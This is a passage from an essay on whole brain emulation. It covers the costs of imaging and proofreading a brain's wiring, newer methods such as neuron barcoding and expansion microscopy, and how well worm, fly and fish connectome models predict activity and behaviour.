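A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years. If costs rose in proportion to volume, imaging a human brain would cost roughly $480 billion to $720 billion. Mass production might make the microscopes much cheaper, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the current cost of running an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those prices, imaging even a mouse brain would cost $700 million to $3.5 billion.

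Larger brains also make the tissue harder to prepare. A brain 15 centimetres long would make five million slices 30 nanometres thick. No microscope could take a slice that wide, so technicians would first have to divide the brain into blocks, which would increase the number of slices several times. Laboratories can reliably process pieces about a millimetre thick, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that cutting brains into such pieces gets harder as the brains get larger. Any tissue lost between two blocks interrupts every axon that crosses the cut.

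### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, the images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a million terabytes) and those of a human brain about 2.4 zettabytes (2,400 exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite a forecast that the world would have about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025, so the uncompressed images of one human brain would have filled about 15% of it.

A program called EM-compressor shrinks electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making neurons harder to trace. This would reduce the data for a whole human brain to about 19 exabytes, which large companies can store. Moving the data also looks manageable. If the imaging took a year, the microscopes would produce about 600 trillion bits per second, or 5 trillion after compression. The network in a Google data centre has carried up to 13,000 trillion bits per second.

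The finished map would take up a few petabytes, far less than the images. A team could save money by processing each image as the microscopes produce it and then deleting it, but the team could not go back later to look for a detail that the emulation turned out to need.

### How long proofreading would take

A proofreader needs about 40 hours to check and correct the local branches of one pyramidal neuron's axon in the mouse cortex. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex and among the hardest to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that outsourced proofreading costs $10 an hour, or $400 for each of these neurons. A commercial service may charge $500 to $1,000.

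Simpler neurons take less time to proofread. The Wellcome report estimated that proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. That is at least 20 times the estimate for imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that the total could exceed $1 billion.

Reviewers of the human sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. This estimate is probably too low, because the sample contains only the part of each neuron that lies within it, and in a whole brain a proofreader would have to follow the axon to its end.

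Schons calculates that a mouse map would cost $1 billion at $10 per neuron for the whole process, and that a human map would have to cost one cent per neuron to stay within the same budget. The cost per neuron fell about 165-fold between the 1986 worm map and recent work on flies. A rodent neuron costs about $1,000 to map, so reaching the human target would require a 100,000-fold reduction.

### Software that corrects software

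PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, automates much of the proofreading. It generates many possible ways of assembling fragments into neurons, and a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores each one by how natural the resulting shape looks. For example, an axon that suddenly doubles back or a cell with two trunks would get a low score. The network processes a larger region than ordinary segmentation software does, so it can reject a join that seems reasonable close up.

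In a preprint, PATHFINDER's developers reported that it increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse brain. Schons puts the new rate at about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that is per hour of a person's work, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost about $75 million at $10 an hour, which is less than the imaging would cost.

The 84-fold improvement may not hold for a whole brain. Missing slices and other flaws in the images cause many of the errors that people have to correct, and a project that images 500 cubic millimetres will have stretches of poor data. Improvements elsewhere have been smaller. In a thin slab of mouse hippocampus, for instance, better images and software made the proofreading of one difficult type of axon about five times as efficient.

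Even with the full improvement, a human brain would need billions of hours of manual work. Dividing the 300 billion hours by 84 gives about 3.6 billion, while PATHFINDER's rate per cubic micrometre gives about 18 billion, equivalent to nine million people working for a year. Mapping a human brain therefore needs software that makes almost no mistakes that people have to fix.

Schons reports that many experts expect to solve proofreading in the near term, and they may well be right. Every correction a proofreader makes can help train the next program, and general progress in AI has been very fast.

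Copying a particular person raises a further difficulty, because PATHFINDER checks whether a neuron looks real, and a wrongly traced neuron can pass that check. If two similar axons run side by side and the software swaps them at a blurred spot, both may still have natural shapes. The resulting map would be a good example of a human brain in general, and statistics drawn from it would hardly change. But it would be wrong about this person's brain, and nobody knows how many such swaps a person's memories or character could survive.

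### Giving each neuron a label

The non-profit research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses harmless viruses to deliver genes for 18 different proteins. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and fills with the proteins they encode. Researchers then use antibodies to make the proteins glow one after another, and read each neuron's combination as a barcode.

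With 18 proteins that are each present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. A mouse brain has about 270 neurons per barcode, but neurons that share a barcode will usually be far apart. If an axon disappears at a damaged slice, software can look for the same barcode on the other side. E11 Bio has matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, and barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with a single colour. In principle, this solves the problem of tracing long axons, because software can follow them across gaps.

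The test covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, or one 50,000th of a mouse brain. The largest remaining problem is getting the genes into every neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leading virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Some neurons also move the proteins along their axons unevenly, so the far end of an axon may appear to have a different barcode from the cell body.

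A more serious obstacle for human emulation is that only living cells can make the barcode proteins. Technicians could not barcode a brain already preserved after death, and a volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain while still alive. E11 Bio's method therefore seems much more useful for mice than for copying people, although mouse maps could supply very good training data for software that works without barcodes.

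### Enlarging the tissue

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with an ordinary light microscope. Technicians soak a piece of tissue in chemicals that form a gel, anchor its molecules to the gel and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions and pulls the molecules apart. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can resolve.

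The LICONN method has shown that light microscopy of expanded brain tissue is good enough for tracing neurons. Researchers used it to image about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, with an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They ran the same kind of segmentation software used in electron microscopy, proofread the results by hand, and achieved comparable accuracy. The method can also use antibodies to show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopy mostly cannot do.

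LICONN is slow at present. At the published rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a mouse brain would take around 370 microscope-years and a human brain close to 900,000. However, the microscope is a standard model and much cheaper than a 91-beam machine.

ExA-SPIM, a light microscope that costs $175,000 to $250,000, records 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times LICONN's rate. It has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in a day per colour, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. A single microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's detail would take about 7 years to image a mouse brain and about 16,000 years to image a human brain, but nobody has built one. Each additional round of protein staining would require another pass over the tissue.

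Expansion also creates a lot of material to handle. A 16-fold increase in length is a 4,096-fold increase in volume, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become nearly 5,000 litres of gel. Technicians usually start with sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick. A section 15 centimetres across would swell to 2.4 metres, so they would have to cut it into smaller pieces, keep track of them and match up the edges afterwards.

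### X-rays

X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so a laboratory could image pieces of several cubic millimetres whole. It would lose fewer axons because it would make far fewer cuts, and it could still examine the same piece later by another method.

X-ray imaging has progressed more slowly than expansion microscopy. One team resolved individual synapses at better than 40 nanometres by freezing the sample and embedding it in radiation-resistant resin, but only under specialised laboratory conditions. Others have imaged whole brains finely enough to see cells but not their connections. An international group called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain at 300 nanometres, which is six times the width of the thinnest axons.

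X-ray imaging is limited mainly by radiation damage and access. Finer detail requires a higher dose of radiation, which eventually destroys the structures the researcher wants to see. The best X-ray beams come from synchrotrons, stadium-sized particle accelerators that already get far more applications than they have time for. Zanichelli and colleagues think X-ray imaging would need significantly better detectors before it could cover a whole mammalian brain.

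### How much of this is a software problem?

If computers have been fast enough since 2005, what remains could be called a software bottleneck, and for tracing neurons that description is fair. By the Wellcome report's figures, proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. With PATHFINDER's rate and the same estimate for imaging, its share falls to about a quarter. Further progress in AI could reduce it to very little, and could do so quickly, because a new program can run on images that laboratories already have.

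Better software can also reduce the amount of imaging needed, because if a program can trace neurons reliably in coarser images, the microscope can record fewer voxels. At 25 nanometres a mouse brain has 3.2 × 10^16 voxels, about one-sixteenth as many as at 10 nanometres, and the human total would fall from 190,000 microscope-years to about 12,000. But the thinnest axons would then be only two voxels across, and at some coarser resolution the images must lose the information needed to trace neurons.

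Another way to save time is to image only the regions under study at synaptic resolution. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* describes this approach, in which researchers follow the main trunk of each neuron in coarser images. It works well for comparing the same circuit in several species. It would not help much with whole brain emulation, which requires mapping synapses throughout the brain.

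Most of the remaining work is physical. People or robots have to fix, stain, cut and mount the tissue, and thousands of microscopes have to scan it. AI may help to design better instruments and run them with fewer staff, but somebody still has to build them, and the chemicals take time to soak in. Schons argues that expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Either would be much cheaper than the Wellcome estimate. Both figures depend on methods that laboratories have so far tried on only a tiny part of a mouse brain. For a first human map, Schons extrapolates to about $100 billion.

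## What models built from worm and fly wiring can predict

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mammal brain, but researchers have had a worm's wiring since 1986 and an adult fly's since 2024. They can already test whether a wiring diagram is enough to make a working model. For flies, it is partly enough. Models that add very little to the wiring correctly predict many of the neurons that carry a signal from a sense organ to a muscle, but they can't make a fly walk. Nobody has tested whether such a model resembles the individual fly it came from more than any other fly.

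### How to judge a brain model

Zanichelli and colleagues want modellers to check predictions of neural activity, responses to interference, and behaviour in a body.

Modellers test predictions of neural activity by holding back some recordings while they build the model, then checking whether it predicts them. This catches a model that has only memorised its data, but a model can pass and still be wrong about which neurons drive which. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both. Models of either kind would predict the recordings equally well, so an experimenter has to silence A to find out which is right. Such tests are more demanding and closer to what an emulation needs, because an emulated person would constantly meet situations that nobody had recorded.

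Behaviour is the easiest test for an inaccurate brain model to pass. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body. Signals from the body went into the worm network, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked highly realistically. Since worms have no legs, the trained network presumably supplied most of the skill.

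In the published reviews of *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer objected that worm circuits also produce rhythms, so the worm's wiring might have contributed. Another asked for a control that replaces the worm's wiring with a shuffled or random network. A shuffled network typically keeps features such as each neuron's number of connections but changes which neurons it connects to. If the shuffled model does just as well, the result doesn't depend on the real wiring.

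### The worm

OpenWorm, a project of the 2010s, combined the worm's connectome with models of ion channels and body mechanics. BAAIWorm, a newer Chinese model, added a closed loop for crawling, in which each movement changes the simulated worm's next sensory input. Schons calls both remarkable given their small budgets, but describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

Sceptics point out that scientists have had the worm's wiring for four decades and still have no convincing digital worm. Lack of money may be part of the reason, but a 2023 experiment suggests a more basic one. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one by one, recorded which others responded, and compared the spread of the signals with the wiring. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) cite this work in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* as showing that anatomical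 connections alone do not predict the spread well, because some signals travel outside synapses.

This is strong evidence because the experimenters caused the activity instead of just watching it. It means a perfect copy of the worm's connectome, run with the usual assumptions, would send many signals to the wrong places. The evidence doesn't show that fly or human wiring is equally uninformative.

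### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues built their model of the fly brain in a few steps:

1. They took 127,400 neurons, and the number of synapses between each pair, from the FlyWire map.
2. They used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits its targets.
3. They made every neuron an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with values from earlier studies of flies.
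4. They multiplied every synapse count by the same constant, 0.275 millivolts, to get the strength of the connection.

The constant was the only number they fitted, and they chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the feeding tube). In the model, one synapse raises its target's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so about 160 synapses have to act on it at once. The model has no spontaneous activity, so its neurons fire only after someone stimulates some of them.

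Because the team had tuned the model to respond to sugar, that response alone is a weak test. But when they shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run with the real wiring.

The other predictions are more impressive. In the largest test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%, so the more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension.

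Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Without the 106 cell types included in that figure, the score is 84%, or about 49 out of 58. Both scores are based on yes-or-no predictions about particular neurons, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding. They do not measure how much of a fly's brain activity or behaviour the model reproduces, and the team warned that the model's firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

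Some of the model's correct predictions were new discoveries. Biologists had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78) onto the same cell. The model predicted that only one group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a separate model of grooming, which identified a type of inhibitory neuron. When experimenters activated these neurons, flies stopped grooming almost at once.

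The failures of Shiu and colleagues' model seem to come from its simplifications. It missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model's neurons don't fire at rest, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed the role of Usnea, which seems to need a slower kind of chemical signal that the model leaves out.

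All these experiments used flies other than the one whose brain was mapped. That makes the result more useful to biologists, because it holds for fruit flies in general, but it provides little evidence about whether a map captures what is peculiar to one animal.

### A stricter test and a runaway circuit

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the same neuron model, without retuning it, to BANC, a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They chose 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down the criteria for success before running the tests. Seven pathways passed, meaning that the signal got through the mapped network but not a shuffled one, and had the expected effect.

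A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's synapses. The fly's main escape neuron supplies only 0.5% of the synapses on the jump muscle's motor neuron, because in a real fly the two also have an electrical connection, which the map doesn't show. Two of the seven passes, both for steering neurons, are less good than they look. The test required more activity in the leg neurons on the stimulated side, but when the team put the model in a body, extra activity on one side turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

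The model simulated the sense of smell badly. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons that help the fly learn about smells. In the model, any odour activated 68% of them, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. Two groups of neurons in the smell pathway excited each other in a loop that never died down. The team got realistic activity by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original value.

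A simple example shows how such a loop can mislead a modeller. Suppose a neuron excites itself, so that its activity r changes as

r(t+1) = g × w × r(t),

where w is the strength that the map gives and g is how strongly the cell responds, which the map does not show. Let w be 1. If g is 0.9, the activity falls to 35% of its starting value after ten steps. If g is 1.1, it grows to 260%. The wiring is identical, and a modest error in an unmeasured number turns a signal that fades into one that explodes.

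Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have studied in general whether a connectome determines a network's activity. They treat one artificial network as the "brain" and train a second with the same connections but unknown neuron properties. The second network can learn to give the right output while its internal activity is quite different from the first's. A connectome therefore often doesn't determine the activity of a network with many feedback loops. They also found that adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough to determine it.

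This probably explains why feeding was such a good subject for Shiu and colleagues. Sugar signals from the mouthparts reach MN9 in two steps, so errors have little chance to recirculate. It also explains why Janne Lappalainen and colleagues added training to the model of the fly's visual system that they published in 2024. They took the connections among 64 types of visual neuron from the connectome and trained the unknown properties until the network could detect motion in videos. Neurons of the same type shared the same values, so the model needed only 734 adjustable numbers for tens of thousands of neurons.

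The network's activity matched recordings of real neurons across dozens of experiments, although the team had not trained it on such recordings. This is good evidence that wiring and a task together can determine much more than wiring alone. But the modellers had to know what the circuit was for. Detecting motion is a reasonable guess for this part of a fly's visual system, but a person's whole brain has no comparable single task.

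### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly that other researchers had built. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

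1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire.
3. The software reads a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One type sets forward speed, for example, and two others set the direction.
4. Controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into leg movements.

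The wiring therefore helps determine whether the fly walks, turns, grooms or feeds, while the controllers produce the walking and grooming movements. The company's engineers set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They describe the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the whole connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the simulated fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's model has none of them. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, the brain model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body.

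The critics are right about the claim, though the company's engineers disclosed the limits. The demonstration shows that a connectome model can send sensible commands to a virtual body. It adds almost nothing to the evidence that the model is faithful, because earlier experiments on feeding and grooming had already tested the part that depends on the wiring. Carboncopies responded in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* by calling for agreed success criteria and ways to measure them.

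### Flies that play video games

Google Research announced the finished map of the male fly's nervous system on 3 September 2026, and within days hobbyists had connected it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) quotes the maker of a version for the shooting game Doom, in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the software translates neural activity into button presses, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells. Another developer's version plays Super Mario 64, making Mario jump and repeatedly bump into walls.

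In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examines the code behind several of these projects and finds that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber learned a single track and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could probably learn the game without the connectome.

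*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), which is more useful as evidence about hardware, describes a home-built machine in which a simulation of the male fly's whole nervous system receives images from a webcam and drives a small walking robot. Hand-written software connects the simulation to the camera and the robot. The simulation runs at 1.46 times real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card. A hobbyist can already simulate an entire fly's nervous system with simple neurons, so faster computers would not fix what is wrong with these models.

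Professional researchers also train controllers around the connectome. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of a network and trained it to move a simulated body. The network learned from fewer examples than networks with other layouts. The wiring seems to be a good starting point for learning to walk, but the network acquired the skill through training.

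### What the wiring does in a body

Minnick and colleagues also put their untrained model in the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for odour sources in arenas with walls. It reached 95% of them, compared with 18% for a shuffled network. When the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses off and a slightly different starting direction, the fly reached 2%.

The team wrote the rule that steers the fly, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears that wiring alone produces a complex behaviour. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and makes the fly turn. The network supplies one number to this rule, the valence, which sets how strongly the fly should approach or avoid the smell. In a simpler arena, flies with no working smell-learning centre found none of the odour sources, but they found every one when the team fixed the valence at a high value.

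Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt and extended the experiment. His simulated fly with intact wiring found 22.8 of 32 sources, compared with 30.25 in the original. With the hand-written turning rule switched off, it found 1.9, no better than a random walk. With the valence fixed at 1, the fly with intact wiring found 23.5 sources and one with shuffled wiring found 22.9. The real wiring therefore mattered because it produced a suitable valence, while the turning rule steered the fly towards the sources.

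Muñoz Arias also ran his own tests on the female and male maps, with simulated muscles and motors. The table shows what each map could do without a hand-built controller for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Female map | Male map |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the proboscis when the mouthparts touch sugar | Yes | Yes |
| Extends the proboscis when the feet touch sugar | No | No |
| Resists when something pushes a leg joint | Yes, but weakly | Yes |
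| Produces a rhythm in the leg circuits | In 3 of 6 legs | In about 5 of 6 legs |
| Activates its escape neurons strongly when an object looms | No | Yes |
| Stands up or walks on six legs | No | No |
| Stays upright in free flight | No | No |

The leg rhythm appeared only when a model of average firing rates replaced the spiking neurons. Some differences between the two flies come from gaps in the female map, whose left visual system is incomplete, so those differences are not good evidence about how individual flies vary.

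The leg reflex is the most convincing result. It appeared in 39 of 40 combinations of map and actuator (artificial muscle or motor), so it does not depend on one particular choice of body. With the more realistic actuators, it was stronger than in any of the shuffled networks, including those that swapped partners only within the same cell type.

Feeding gave a different result. When Muñoz Arias swapped the partners of neurons within each cell type, MN9 fired about as fast as before or faster. When he kept the partners and shuffled the synapse counts, MN9 nearly stopped firing. A model can therefore get feeding right with many of the individual connections wrong. If a person's memories depend on exactly which cells of a type connect to each other, getting feeding right is no evidence that a model would preserve them.

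### Predicting a fish's brain activity

The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or ZAPBench, tests how well programs predict the activity of some 70,000 neurons recorded in one larval zebrafish, whose wiring Harvard, Janelia and Google are mapping. A program receives either about 4 seconds or about 4 minutes of the recording and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2025, tried programs that treat each neuron's activity as a series of numbers and others that predict the recording as a video.

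These programs don't use the fish's wiring, so a high score would not show that a connectome can be turned into a working brain. Once the map of the same fish is ready, modellers can use the benchmark to measure how much the wiring improves the predictions. They could also give the program another fish's wiring. If the fish's own wiring gave better predictions, that would be the first good evidence that a connectome captures something individual about how a vertebrate's brain works.

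Even then, the benchmark would cover only part of what an emulation must do. The recordings track calcium, which changes too slowly to show every spike, and half a minute is too short to reveal errors in memory or temperament. Another model, simZFish, covers behaviour instead, by linking a simulated body to a simple network that responds to visual motion. It has also run in a swimming robot. Nobody has yet combined a complete map of a fish's brain, predictions of that brain's activity and a body.

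### From flies to mammals

These methods should also work for mammals. Modellers of a mouse brain can shuffle its wiring, hold back recordings and silence neurons, but missing information about electrical connections and cell properties will probably cause the same problems. Models built from simple neurons and synapse counts may also identify short pathways in mammals, especially for reflexes.

Models built from the wiring of human cortex probably won't score as high as the fly models. Fly researchers know what many individual neurons do and can find the same ones in every fly, so they know where to put a signal in and where to read it out. Mineault points out that wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what their brains do, whereas learning has a much larger role in the cortex of mammals. A modeller of human cortex would have no list of neurons with known effects to check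 the model against.

Human thought also involves far longer chains of neurons than a fly's response to sugar, and the fly models can fail when a path is only slightly longer. Real flies extend the proboscis when they taste sugar with their feet, but the signal takes three or four steps to reach MN9 instead of two, and in Muñoz Arias's models it never arrived.

Existing mammal models cannot settle the matter because they lack complete wiring. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the mouse visual cortex, inferred the connections from several datasets, and adjusted them until the model's firing resembled recordings from live mice. Many other sets of connections might have fitted the recordings as well.

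Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding about small subsets of neurons is encouraging because the largest recordings in mice cover only 1 or 2% of the brain. If a few well-chosen neurons are enough to determine the unknown values, researchers don't have to record every neuron. But the recordings would have to come from the same brain as the map. For a human emulation, surgeons would need to implant electrodes in the volunteer's brain and record from it before the scan. Someone who had died before the project began could supply only the wiring.

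## What a wiring diagram leaves out

Models built from worm and fly wiring often fail because the map omits something they need, such as an electrical connection or the way a cell responds to its inputs. Better images could supply some of this, but researchers can learn the rest only from living tissue. The largest part of the rest is the rules by which experience changes synapses. These rules matter a great deal for safety because they govern how a copied person would change in the months and years after the scan.

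| What the wiring leaves out | Can images of dead tissue show it? | What else researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Largely, from its size | Recordings to calibrate each kind of synapse |
| Types of receptor and ion channel | Some, with antibodies | Recordings of how cells with each mixture behave |
| Gap junctions (electrical connections) | Sometimes, with difficulty | Recordings of how much current they pass |
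| Neuromodulators and peptides | Partly: which cells could send and receive them | Gene activity to infer the routes, sensors in living tissue for the levels |
| Glia | Their shapes and positions | Experiments on what they do to nearby neurons |
| Rules by which synapses change | No | Before-and-after experiments on living neurons |

Brain processes run at very different speeds, and scientists know less about the slower ones. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Its synapses weaken with use and recover over seconds or less. Long-term plasticity strengthens or weakens them over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, synapses grow and disappear, which changes the wiring. As *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out, the slower processes depend on more complicated molecular machinery.

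### Milliseconds: how one neuron drives another

The fly model by Shiu and colleagues gives every synapse the same strength. Mammals have many small synapses and a few very large ones, so a model of a mammal's brain needs a strength for each. Until 2021 nobody had shown that a synapse's strength could be estimated from an image.

In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler, Köstinger and colleagues measured strength and size at the same connections. According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, the team cut thin slices of mouse brain, put glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons of the cortex, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They also filled both cells with dye so that they could later find every synapse between the pair under an electron microscope. Strength rose in proportion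 to size, so a synapse twice as large has roughly twice the effect.

This is one of the most encouraging results for whole brain emulation, because it converts something visible under a microscope into a number that a model needs. It covers only connections between pyramidal neurons in one area of mouse cortex, and other kinds will need their own calibration. Holler and colleagues also found that a synapse has, on average, at least 2.7 sites where it can release neurotransmitter, whereas the usual view had been that it releases one packet at a time. A model may therefore need to represent how a synapse's output varies from spike to spike, as well as its average strength.

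The effect of a synapse also depends on the receptors that receive the chemical, and different receptors look the same under an electron microscope. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LICONN, gives this as a main reason for labelling proteins in expanded tissue. The team also trained software to predict the positions of two synaptic proteins from the structure alone. However, those two proteins mark where a synapse is, and telling apart many types of receptor would probably be harder.

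The memo puts the current limit at four to six proteins per imaging pass and about 20 in total. Reading 20 would take four or five passes, so imaging would take four or five times as long. Schons has warned that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

Ion channels matter as much as receptors. The neuroscientist Eve Marder and her colleagues found that wiring did not determine the firing rhythm of even a two-neuron circuit. They took two neurons from a crustacean's stomach that have no natural connection and used a computer to link them with artificial inhibitory synapses, and the cells began to fire in turn. The team could greatly change the speed of this rhythm by altering the strength of the synapses, or by leaving the synapses alone and altering a single current through one cell's membrane.

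### Electrical connections

Most connectomes leave out gap junctions, where current passes directly from one neuron to another. The two membranes at a gap junction lie only 2 to 3 nanometres apart, which makes these junctions hard to recognise even in electron microscope images.

A connection between neurons can matter far more than its number of synapses suggests. When something touches a worm's tail, the worm moves forward. The sensory neurons responsible make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but the worm needs only one of those classes in order to move forward, and the link to it consists of two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. Someone who ranked the connections by number of synapses would probably have picked the wrong route.

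*Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior* (Choe, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a gap junction. Young worms that run short of food can enter a tough, dormant stage called dauer. Dauer worms back away from an unpleasant chemical for about one bend of the body, while adults do so for about two. The team compared the wiring of the two stages and found that every connection unique to dauers in the relevant circuit was a gap junction. They then added an artificial gap junction in adults between two neurons that are normally joined this way only in dauers. These adults stopped retreating about as soon as dauers do. Adding a junction between two neurons that lack a dauer-only connection had no such effect.

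This is strong causal evidence because the experimenters changed one connection and saw the behaviour change. Dauers and adults were about equally likely to start retreating and differed only in how long they retreated. A model without the junctions might therefore pass a test of whether the animal responds but still get the length of the retreat wrong.

Antibodies may solve much of the problem of detecting gap junctions. *Rapid reconstruction of neural circuits using tissue expansion and light sheet microscopy* describes software that identified likely gap junctions in expanded fly tissue from clusters of one junction protein. Flies have eight such proteins, so a full map would need several more labels.

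### Seconds to minutes: chemicals that change the circuit

Short-term changes at a single synapse are fairly well understood, and the more detailed of the 2025 brain models already includes them. Neuromodulators are harder to model. These chemicals, which include dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides, can drift well beyond the synapse and change how groups of neurons behave for seconds, minutes or hours.

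Marder has mainly studied a cluster of about 27 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. The cluster produces a fast rhythm and a slow one, and many of its neurons can switch between them. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the cluster. A synapse may have no effect under one mixture of these chemicals and a strong effect under another, and a neuron that fires steadily may start firing in bursts. The anatomy stays the same throughout, so a perfect map of it would show the circuit's possible behaviors but not which one was occurring.

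Cornelia Bargmann found something similar in a worm neuron that detects the scent of other worms. Its wiring supports two behaviours, and a neuropeptide receptor helps select between them. The neuron's chemical synapses make the worm avoid the scent, while its gap junctions help draw worms together. The receptor can quieten the cell on the other side of those gap junctions, which suppresses the gathering and leaves other responses intact.

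Vertebrates have such switches too. Around dawn, cells in the retina release dopamine, which changes the retina's circuits from night vision to day vision.

Some modulators carry signals themselves. Randi and colleagues' *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) attributes part of the mismatch between the worm's wiring and its activity to peptides that neurons release outside synapses, some of which activate other cells within seconds. The paper also suggests that this signalling may work especially well in a tiny animal, because peptides have to diffuse and a large brain may limit their speed and reach. The worm result is therefore stronger evidence that emulations need to include modulators than that human neurons routinely send fast signals this way.

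Researchers can infer many of the routes that chemical signals could take. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map, built by combining the worm's anatomy with data on which cells make each peptide, which cells make its receptor and which peptides bind to which receptors. A human version would be a much larger project but is possible in principle. A map of routes doesn't show how much of each chemical is present at a given moment. Measuring that requires sensors in living tissue, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues these exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of known signals.

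Chemical regulation may take few numbers to describe, as Bostrom argued, but it can have a large effect if it determines which of several behaviours a circuit produces.

Glia are the least understood item in the table. Preservation keeps them in place and microscopes show their shapes well, but Zanichelli and colleagues count their functional importance among the field's open questions. A model can replace glia with constants if they mostly supply neurons with nutrients and clear away waste, but not if they adjust synapses during learning.

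### Hours and days: why fixed synapses cannot remember

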